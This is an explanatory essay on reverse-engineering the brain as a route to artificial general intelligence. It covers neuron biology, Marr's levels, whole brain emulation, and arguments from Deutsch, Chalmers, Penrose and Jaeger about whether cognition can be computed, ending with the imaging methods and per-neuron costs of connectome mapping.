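# Reverse-engineering the brain as a route to AI, and the argument from physical possibility

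## What it means to reverse-engineer a brain

Reverse engineering means studying an existing system to learn how it works, well enough to build something that does the same. Engineers do this with competitors' products and with old software whose developers have left. Some researchers want to do it with the brain, and expect the work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. They focus on the brain because it is the only undisputed example of general intelligence.

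In *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, Schierwagen (2018) describes reverse engineering as breaking a system down and then trying to assemble a duplicate, often as a computer model. Investigators break the system down by function (the smaller abilities that make up seeing or remembering) and by structure (the pieces of tissue). This method works only if the parts behave in roughly the same way alone as they do inside the whole, a condition that most machines meet but that Schierwagen doubts brains do.

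### Neurons, synapses and scale

Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's signalling. A typical neuron receives input through branching arms called dendrites and sends output along a fibre called an axon. When the input is strong enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that runs down the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. There the spike releases chemicals that cross a tiny gap and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. At some synapses, current passes directly from cell to cell instead.

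A spike either happens or it doesn't, but the rate of spikes also carries information. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only function is to signal that the body has stretched. The further the body stretches, the faster the neuron fires.

The connections also change with experience. Neuroscientists use "plasticity" to mean the lasting changes in neurons and synapses by which a brain learns. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Synapses remain the best-known site of change, but in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also lists the insulation around axons and the activity of genes. He compares plasticity to the variables in a computer program, which the program can overwrite as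 it runs.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine act on a timescale between those of spikes and learning. These chemicals spread through whole regions and alter how circuits there behave for seconds or minutes, so the same wiring can do different things at different times. They are hard to measure. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the number of known neuromodulatory signals in the hundreds and note that existing sensors cover only a small fraction of them.

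Four animals come up again and again in this subject. The rounded neuron counts and the volumes below are those of Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume of brain or nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 7,300 | 0.002 mm³ |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 54.5 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
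| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

Researchers have counted the cells of the worm and the fly one by one. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives 302 neurons for the adult worm, with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 electrical ones. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) traced 139,255 neurons in a single female fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*.

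The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. Another group's study of five elderly women gives an interval of about 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. The uncertainty hardly matters here, since any of these numbers is roughly a thousand times the number in a mouse brain.

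### Marr's three levels

A complete list of parts would not settle what it takes to understand them. David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, gave an answer in his book *Vision* (1982) that neuroscientists and AI researchers still use. He held that understanding an information-processing machine requires explaining it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions, whatever is inside the machine.

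The middle level is the procedure, along with the way the machine represents numbers. A cash register that uses decimal digits can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes 9, while a binary one reaches the same total by different steps. The bottom level is the material, which might be gears or transistors. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same procedure that the transistors carry out.

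Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and much of the later dispute depends on that claim. Correct totals alone don't show which procedure produced them, and someone with a full inventory of the gears may not realise that the machine adds. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

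Evidence can still bear on the middle level, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions. In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed a procedure by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that this procedure was wrong, and better supported a replacement they published in 1979. Their account of what the brain was computing did not change.

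### Three projects with one name

People use the phrase "reverse-engineering the brain" for at least three undertakings, which aim at different levels and would deliver different things.

One way to reverse-engineer a brain is whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model that copies the brain's parts and connections closely enough to behave as that brain would. This approach starts at the level of physical material. It needs a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, as well as measurements of how the different kinds of cell behave. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. An emulation has to match them by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

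If this project succeeded, it would produce a working copy of a particular brain, presumably including whatever that brain had learned. Researchers could run experiments on the copy that they could never run on an animal or a patient. But they might still be unable to explain what procedure the copy follows, just as a mechanic can duplicate a cash register gear by gear without knowing any arithmetic.

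Another project is to recover the brain's method of learning and thinking and write it as an ordinary program. This project targets Marr's middle level, on the assumption that engineers can leave out most of the biology. Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* illustrates the difference with a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that drives rhythmic gut movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have studied these cells for decades without fully explaining how they produce their rhythm, but a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of code.

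Successfully reverse-engineering the brain would produce a program that starts with little knowledge and learns in something like the way a person does. It would not contain any particular person's memories. The approach appeals partly because the brain needs little data and little power. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, estimates that large language models train on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million, and that the brain runs on 20 watts. People also learn from sight and touch, so comparing word counts is not quite fair, but a gap of five orders of magnitude suggests that engineers could learn something from the brain's method.

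The remaining project can begin without any theory of how the brain works. Researchers record the activity of many neurons, train a large AI model on the recordings, and test how well it predicts activity that was not in the training data. A neural foundation model is a model of this kind trained on many brain recordings and then adapted to new animals, people or tasks. Ganguli writes of "digital twins of the brain", on which scientists could test interventions before trying them on a real brain.

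Such a model certainly provides predictions, but these do not show whether it contains the brain's procedure, just as correct totals do not show how a cash register adds. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it would most likely make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Recordings of neurons hold much more information than a diary does. Whether they hold enough is a question of identifiability, which is whether the available measurements fit only one mechanism or fit many equally well.

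### Brain-like AI and artificial neural networks

Today's leading AI systems run on "neural networks", which can give the impression that somebody has already completed the second of these projects and recovered the brain's method. The name goes back to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices could perform simple calculations. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting a number, or weight, on each connection. This idea had roots in Hebb's work, and modern networks still learn this way.

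Artificial neural networks borrowed from neuroscience, but only to a limited extent. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts picture is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. A modern network needs five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience. But convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, do follow a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats.

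From here on, "brain-like AI" means AI that works by the same main principles of learning and thinking as the brain. Artificial neurons are not enough to make a system brain-like, and such a system might not need anything resembling a neuron. Byrnes, who uses the term "brain-like AGI" in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, also counts systems whose designers discovered the brain's principles independently, without studying brains. The boundary is blurry. Byrnes acknowledges that some ingredients of human intelligence, including learning algorithms, are present throughout current machine learning, and that others, such as explicit planning, are present only in some systems. He thinks a few are mostly missing.

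### General intelligence, cognition and consciousness

People disagree about where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures it by giving AI systems versions of the tests psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this does not settle whether a system may depend on a person to prompt it. Byrnes emphasizes the ability to work without that dependence, and asks for much more than passing tests. The example in Byrnes's revised series is founding a company and building it over years to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help.

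All these definitions concern cognition, meaning abilities such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and planning. Consciousness is whether the system feels anything, for example whether it feels pain as well as showing a pain response. A machine might conceivably have all these abilities without feeling anything, and Byrnes says explicitly that brain-like AGI, as he defines it, need not be conscious.

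Some theories link cognition and consciousness. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes strong computationalism as the view that cognition is computation. This implies substrate independence, the claim that cognition depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The paper says that this is "perhaps" true of consciousness too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that consciousness requires the right physical makeup. On this view, an AI could match human thought at Marr's middle level, but this would not show that it was conscious. The paper also argues that if consciousness has its own effects in the physical world, no system that only computes could reproduce everything a conscious person does. That condition is highly uncertain, but anyone who accepts it has to consider consciousness when asking what machines will be able to do.

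### The argument in dispute

The case for expecting AGI by this route is that brains produce general intelligence by physical processes, so people can in principle work out whatever a brain does and build it into a machine.

Those who accept the argument disagree about what to do with it. Some would copy a brain in detail. Others, including Byrnes, think copying its learning method is enough. *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) similarly appeals to substrate independence to justify borrowing the brain's design without its exact physical architecture. A third group expects AI to decode the brain, as the program AlphaFold did for protein structures.

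Some opponents of the argument don't believe in a soul or anything else beyond physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their position strict materialism, and reject the argument because they think nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of something as complex as a human mind. Another school holds that cognition depends on living matter, so a program running on silicon would lack something essential however faithfully it copied the brain's organisation. Some neuroscientists have no objection in principle but doubt that wiring diagrams and recordings can reveal how a nervous system works. Some people in AI expect a different kind of system to reach AGI first.

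## The argument that anything a brain does can in principle be built

Getting from physical brains to an AGI that somebody has actually built takes five claims.

1. Physical processes do all the work of cognition.
2. A computer can simulate those processes accurately enough.
3. A system that runs the right computation has the same cognitive abilities as the brain.
4. People can find out which computation that is.
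5. They can do so at a bearable cost and in a bearable time.

The existence of physical brains supports only claim 1. If brains are physical and intelligent, then general intelligence can exist under the laws of physics. Claim 2 rests on a thesis about what computers can simulate. Claim 3 rests on substrate independence, since a simulated brain would share the organisation of a real one but not its material. Claim 4 depends on what instruments can measure in a living brain and whether those measurements fit only one mechanism. Claim 5 depends on money, patience and how fast the work grows with the size of the brain.

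Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, divide the middle of this list similarly, asking whether the brain's dynamics are computable at all, whether hardware that could really exist could run the simulation, and whether the simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. Someone can accept the physical premise and still reject a later claim, as Landgrebe and Smith reject claim 4.

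### Two meanings of "possible"

"Possible" can mean that nature has made a thing or that people can make it. Living cells are possible in the first sense, since they have existed for more than three billion years, but that doesn't show that people can make one from non-living parts. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a complete bacterial genome from laboratory-made DNA, but they had to put it into an existing bacterium to get a living cell.

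Chemists have made some progress from the other direction. *A Matter of Time* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader on self-reproduction in synthetic cells with no biological ingredients. But reproduction is only part of what a cell does, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) lists the rest: a free-living cell makes all its own large molecules from outside materials, maintains the internal conditions they need, assembles them into a working whole, and passes that organisation on to its descendants. Apparently nobody has yet built a cell from non-living parts that does all of this.

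In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues from the first sense of "possible" to the second. He points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

The cell is a difficult case for this argument. Unguided chemistry produced the first cells, but researchers have not made one from nonliving chemicals despite decades of work. Chalmers allows centuries for AI, so this failure doesn't refute him. But it does show that we can infer very little about when something will be built from the fact that it arose naturally.

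### Deutsch's principle

The usual support for claim 2 goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. He argued that a single such machine, given the right program, could carry out any step-by-step procedure. Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent conclusion by a different method, and the claim became known as the Church-Turing thesis.

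Turing had in mind procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. His thesis does not imply that a brain carries out such a procedure. Chandaria and colleagues call the mistake of thinking that it implies this the "Church-Turing fallacy", a term they take from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini.

Claim 2 requires a much stronger premise, the physical Church-Turing thesis that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The physicist David Deutsch (1985) gave this thesis its best-known form in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He proposed that every "finitely realizable physical system", which includes any object someone could experiment on, can be "perfectly simulated by a universal model computing machine operating by finite means".

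A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the real system, even by comparing statistics over many trials. A machine operates by finite means if each step takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. A pendulum can start from any of a continuum of positions, but only countably many finite strings of symbols exist to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a theoretical universal quantum computer. He argued that nothing physicists then knew about the forces of nature ruled out its simulating any real finite system perfectly. The quantum computer is faster at some tasks, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute all the same functions of whole numbers.

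Deutsch regarded the principle as a claim about the world, like the conservation of energy, that logic does not guarantee and observation could indirectly undermine. He described a hypothetical device that would report whether any given program ever finishes, a problem that no Turing machine can solve in general. If the device classified a program as endless but the program stopped when run on an ordinary computer, the device would be shown to be wrong. A physical theory that allowed such a device could therefore be tested in the normal way, and if the theory held up, Deutsch's principle would be false.

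In 2012 Deutsch wrote more confidently that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. He made the argument in "Creative blocks", an essay for Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. Universality means that a program can emulate whatever the laws of physics require objects to do, in arbitrarily fine detail, "provided it is given enough time and memory". A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes the full essay, where he says he proved this universality in the 1980s.

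Other physicists and computer scientists are more cautious. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, wrote that nobody had derived the principle from the laws of physics, even in a weaker form that requires only approximation to any chosen accuracy. One reason is that physicists do not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so it is unclear whether a computer can simulate an evaporating black hole. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) adds that each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, and some versions may be true and others false.

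The gap in the proof is probably less serious for brains than it sounds. Neurons consist of membranes, ions and proteins at body temperature, and physicists understand the laws governing such matter very well. Claim 2 needs the approximate version of the thesis, and only for the physics that affects how a brain works. Black holes matter to the argument only if that physics includes quantum gravity.

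Assuming "enough time and memory" is a bigger concession. An ordinary computer may have to store about 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* interacting two-state quantum particles. For 300 particles, that is roughly 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking depended on large-scale quantum effects, simulating it on ordinary hardware would be possible in principle but intractable in practice. Quantum computers would help, but they would have to be very large.

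Deutsch's essay also gives little support to reverse-engineering the brain. Writing before large language models, he said that the field of AGI had made no progress at all in sixty years, and he blamed bad philosophy. He called the whole problem one of philosophy, "not computer science or neurophysiology". In his view, people are distinguished by their ability to create new explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and programmers cannot specify what an AGI should do until somebody understands how that works.

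He was nevertheless optimistic that the missing piece was small, perhaps a single idea. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, he argued, so the information for doing it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But those differences build on everything else in an ape's genome, so a small addition would be enough only for someone who already had the equivalent of the rest.

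### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers tries to get all the way from physics to a prediction. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, and his argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long. By "before long" he means within centuries.

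Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The heart and the liver appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no good evidence that the brain is an exception. He has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he finds little support for the stronger view that nonphysical processes influence behaviour in a way nobody could emulate. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

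The argument depends most on the premise about capacity, because it combines claims 2, 4 and 5. Chalmers defends this premise partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. But to emulate a brain this way, researchers would need to know what state its parts are in and which laws describe them at the chosen level of detail. Copying a brain piece by piece might spare researchers from having to understand how it thinks, but they would have to measure vastly more.

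He also supports the premise by arguing that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is reasonable evidence that people will make further progress. Whether it is evidence that they will eventually understand and simulate a human brain depends on the remaining obstacles, and whether physics can be simulated has no bearing on those.

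The last premise is close to true by definition. Chalmers counts something as an emulation only if it simulates the brain's internal processes in enough detail "to replicate approximate patterns of behavior", and for this argument he measures intelligence purely by behaviour. By that measure, a machine that behaves as an intelligent person would is intelligent. John Searle objected that a simulation of a mind might not be a mind, and *From Maps to Metabolism* raises the objection again, but it threatens claim 3 only if whatever the simulation lacks also affects what the system can do.

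Chalmers restricts what counts as a defeater so that the qualifier "absent defeaters" does not make his prediction impossible to refute. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their existing capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of interest, and deliberate prevention. A nuclear war would count, and so would a worldwide decision not to build AI.

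Failing to work out how the brain operates would not count as an obstacle to using the capacity to emulate it. If neuroscientists worked for five hundred years in peace and with plenty of money, and still could not emulate a brain, the premise that people have this capacity would be false. A shortage of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that it could mean either that people cannot use their capacity or that they never had it.

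In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also thought that most neuroscientists considered the popular dates for whole-brain emulation too optimistic.

### Penrose and non-computable physics

The best-known denial of claim 2 comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who builds on an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Both start from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could list and that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that is true but that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so has an ability that the system lacks. Since the same reasoning applies to every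 such system, they conclude that no computer program can capture what mathematicians do.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system is consistent, because Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the system never contradicts itself. Mathematicians can judge this for simple systems, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a human mind, and human mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. A program that reasoned like a person could be in the same position, able to establish the truth of many such statements about other systems but not its own consistency.

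Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, makes a related argument from theorems that mathematicians have proved although they lie outside computers' logic. It has a similar difficulty, because when a theorem can't be proved from one set of axioms, mathematicians prove it from stronger ones, which programmers can also give to a computer.

Penrose, who does not believe in a soul, concludes that some physical process in the brain must be non-computable, and looks for it in the unfinished theory of quantum gravity. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states, and measuring it leaves only one of them. Penrose thinks that gravity causes this collapse and that no algorithm could produce the outcome. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

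Chandaria and colleagues recount the dispute over the physics. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that a quantum superposition could survive in warm brain tissue for between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons work over milliseconds to tenths of a second, so even the longest time in his range is about ten billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed the calculation in 2002, and some more recent experiments report quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, though these findings remain contested.

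Confirming these quantum effects would still fall far short of proving Penrose's conclusion. Ordinary quantum effects are computable, as Deutsch's paper shows, though simulating them may be slow. Penrose needs evidence of a new kind of physics that no computer can simulate, and evidence that neurons use it. So far, his case rests mostly on the Gödel argument.

Hava Siegelmann raised a similar possibility without relying on quantum mechanics. She proved that certain artificial neural networks could compute functions beyond any Turing machine if their connection weights were real numbers of unlimited precision. Chandaria and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask whether brains use continuous quantities that digital simulation would lose. But the extra power comes from the infinite string of digits in each weight, and synapses are so small that random molecular motion would scramble all but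 the first few digits.

Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism. Chalmers therefore replies that even if Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same non-computable process. Claim 2 would then be false for ordinary computers, but people might still build a machine that thinks. They would first need to work out the new physics and then build hardware that uses it.

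### Jaeger and colleagues on relevance

Jaeger and colleagues deny that cognition is computation for a different reason. They contrast the "small world" of an algorithm, in which somebody has already defined all the problems and options, with the "large world" in which organisms live. An animal in a forest faces an indefinite number of features that might matter, and before it can solve a problem, it has to settle what the problem is. They call the ability to do this relevance realization, and attribute it to every living thing, including bacteria.

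They argue that no algorithm could fully determine what is relevant. An algorithm that searches for the relevant features first needs a defined set of features to search. Choosing that set also requires judging relevance, which takes another search with its own set, and so on without end. A programmer cannot supply one general definition of relevance either, because relevant things have no property in common across all situations. If organisms can do this anyway, they must be doing something other than running an algorithm.

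This ability, they think, comes from organisms making themselves. A cell's enzymes drive the chemistry that produces more enzymes, and constantly having to keep itself alive gives the cell goals of its own. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called such a system "closed to efficient causation", meaning that every component that makes something is itself made by another component in the system. Rosen argued that no computer model could completely capture a system of this kind. If so, Jaeger and colleagues write, living things are a counterexample to the physical Church-Turing thesis.

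Rosen's circle is easiest to see in symbols, which *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out:

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f), with β = B

Metabolism, *f*, turns food *A* into products *B*. A repair process, Φ, uses *B* to rebuild *f*. Replication, β, uses *f* to rebuild Φ. Something must then produce β, and Rosen avoids an endless chain of producers by identifying β with the products *B*. So *B* is both a product of the system and a process that rebuilds Φ. Programmers routinely use functions that take other functions as inputs, so this dual role need not be a problem for a computer.

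Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) took this approach in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*. They wrote Rosen's circle in the lambda calculus, a formal language for functions with the same computing power as a Turing machine, and an expression in that language satisfies all the equations together. *An expression of closure to efficient causation in terms of lambda-calculus* concludes that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating such a system. It leaves open whether Rosen's circle includes everything important about being alive.

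Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects to Rosen's assumptions instead. Rosen's proof assumes that an organism does not change over time and that its material makes no difference. Anyone who thinks cognition grows out of the activity of a living body, as Jaeger and colleagues do, can hardly accept either assumption. The circle also looks less paradoxical once time is included, because today's enzymes make tomorrow's, and a program can work through that process step by step. The program has to start with all the parts in place, as a newly divided cell does.

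*Closing the Loop* (2024) agrees with much of what Jaeger and colleagues say about organisms but argues that they define computation too narrowly, around Turing machines and conventional hardware. This objection supports the case for building a mind more than it supports claim 2, because if life needs a kind of computing that goes beyond Turing machines, ordinary computers still cannot do it.

These replies don't resolve the regress about relevance, because it does not depend on Rosen. But Jaeger and colleagues also explain how organisms escape it. A bacterium swims towards sugar because many generations of trial and error eliminated bacteria that did otherwise. Evolution never had to define "relevant" in advance, and it isn't obvious why a program shaped by trial and error would have to. They answer that evolution keeps creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, whereas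 a program always works inside a frame that came from outside it. It is an open question whether a learning system with a body and a rich enough environment would be confined to such a frame, and they rather assume that it would.

Jaeger and colleagues also concede that their account needs no new forces or laws of physics, and that algorithms can approximate or mimic what organisms do. Suppose a computer simulated every molecule in an animal's brain and body to very high accuracy, using only the known laws. Either the simulated animal would pick out what matters in its surroundings about as well as the real one, or the known laws would be incomplete. Jaeger and colleagues reject the second option. They could still say that the simulation would never capture everything the animal and its descendants might do, but AGI requires only that a machine have the relevant abilities.

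*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) is about consciousness, but it suggests a useful test for objections based on what computers can compute. Such an objection must hold that digital systems lack some essential problem-solving ability. Penrose names insight into Gödel's statements. Jaeger and colleagues also name an ability, but they allow that algorithms can mimic it, which makes it difficult to say which task a sufficiently good imitation would fail.

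### Chaos and exact copies

A more everyday worry about claim 2 is that brains may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until they affect everything. Every simulation starts from slightly wrong measurements and rounds its numbers, so it would eventually diverge from the brain it was copying.

A one-line rule shows how quickly this can happen. It replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), then does the same to each result. One run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001.

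| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000000 | 0.3000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04338 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.877 | 0.065 |
| 22 | 0.685 | 0.981 | 0.296 |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.075 | 0.789 |

On average the gap doubles at each step. After 23 doublings it is about 8.4 million times its original size, and the two runs no longer resemble each other. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately hardly helps, because it delays the separation by only three or four steps.

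In the long term, though, the two runs behave alike. For almost every starting point, the numbers average 0.5, falling below 0.1 about 20.5% of the time and between 0.4 and 0.6 about 12.8%. Someone with only these statistics could not tell which run they came from.

An emulation needs the right kind of behaviour in this sense, but it does not have to follow one exact path, and real brains do not repeat an exact path either. If a person could live the same morning twice, random molecular motion would change the timing of individual spikes, and the person might choose different words at breakfast. They would still speak the same language and recognise their children. Memories and skills last for years in a noisy brain, so they cannot depend on the details that chaos scrambles. An emulation must reproduce those lasting features, which takes more than matching averages.

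In the same example, changing the 4 in the rule to 3.83 makes nearly every run soon settle into repeating three numbers, roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. This error of about 4% in the rule destroyed the long-run behaviour, which was unaffected by an error of one part in three million in the starting point. A brain emulation could probably tolerate small mistakes about what each neuron was doing at the moment of copying. Mistakes about how neurons respond to their inputs, or about how synapses change, could be much more damaging, and the physical Church-Turing thesis doesn't provide a way to find those rules.

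## The view that a brain can be copied in detail

Supporters of whole brain emulation expect to find those rules by studying neurons and synapses, and to get nearly everything else from a scan. If a computer starts with the right wiring and updates each part correctly from moment to moment, it should reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain, even if no one understands how that behaviour arises.

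Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this idea into a technical plan in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Their plan required good scans, good models of the parts and enough computing power, but they could not say how much biological detail an emulation needs. Their estimates of the computing power for a human brain therefore range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. About fifteen AI chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, while 10³⁰ would take more than five hundred billion machines like El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues, who quote these estimates, still call the requirement radically uncertain.

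Much of the appeal of copying a brain is that more money can speed up the work, whereas a theory of intelligence requires insight. Preserved tissue doesn't move or decay, so a laboratory can spend years imaging it, or buy twice as many microscopes and finish in half the time. Most of the work of learning how the parts behave may also need doing only once, since a given type of neuron probably works in much the same way in everyone. All this assumes that the parts behave roughly the same inside a brain as they do in isolation, which Schierwagen doubts.

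### From living tissue to a running model

Researchers begin while the animal is alive, because they need recordings of its neurons to set up the model and later to check it. They then kill the animal and pump chemicals through its brain to fix its structure in place, and the steps that follow destroy the brain.

To trace the wiring, researchers need images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so they use electron microscopes. In one method, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass a beam of electrons through each. In another, the electron beam scans the surface of a block of tissue, and a knife or an ion beam shaves off a thin layer to expose the next surface. Both methods produce a stack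 of grey images that show cell membranes clearly but contain little information about which molecules are where.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers grow a gel through it, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and add water. The gel swells, commonly by 4 to 16 times in each direction, and pulls the tissue's proteins apart. After sixteenfold expansion, a detail 20 nanometres wide becomes 320 nanometres wide, which a light microscope can resolve. Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes can mark chosen proteins, so the same images show wiring and some chemistry. The main drawback is that imaging is slow. In 2025 a team using a method called LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three hundred years to image the whole mouse brain, although the team used a standard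 instrument and faster optics exist.

Software then follows each neuron from image to image. One millimetre of axon can pass through 50,000 images, and a single mistake can split a neuron in two or fuse it with its neighbour. People correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading.

A finished map still lacks the strength of each synapse and the readiness of each neuron to fire. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which Holler and colleagues recorded from slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue by electron microscopy, and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Emulating a mammal would depend heavily on such structural clues, because current recordings miss most of the brain. Light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and the best mouse recordings cover about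 a million of the animal's 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

Next, modellers choose equations for the neurons. The simplest common choice, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, adds up a neuron's input while some of the total leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when the total passes a threshold. This can take only 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations model the channels that let ions through the membrane and can need more than a thousand. Modellers can also divide each neuron into compartments with their own equations, so that a dendrite can process signals before they reach the rest of the cell.

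The model then needs a body, real or simulated, that turns light and touch into spikes and spikes into movement. Some researchers want a close copy of the original body, because a person's motor skills fit their own limbs and hormones affect their mood. Others point out that people remain themselves after losing limbs or receiving cochlear implants. For AGI, a generic body would presumably be enough if the emulation could adapt to it.

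Testing a copy is hard because even a good one will drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tolerating any difference smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. The ZAPBench test provides ten seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and scores models on how well they predict the next thirty seconds in more than 70,000 neurons. A model could do well on this just by picking up statistical patterns, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want tests in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and compare what happens.

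### What a scan would cost

The 1986 worm connectome cost roughly $5 million in today's money, or about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The table multiplies several per-neuron costs by the number of neurons in a mouse brain and in a human brain.

| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
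| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
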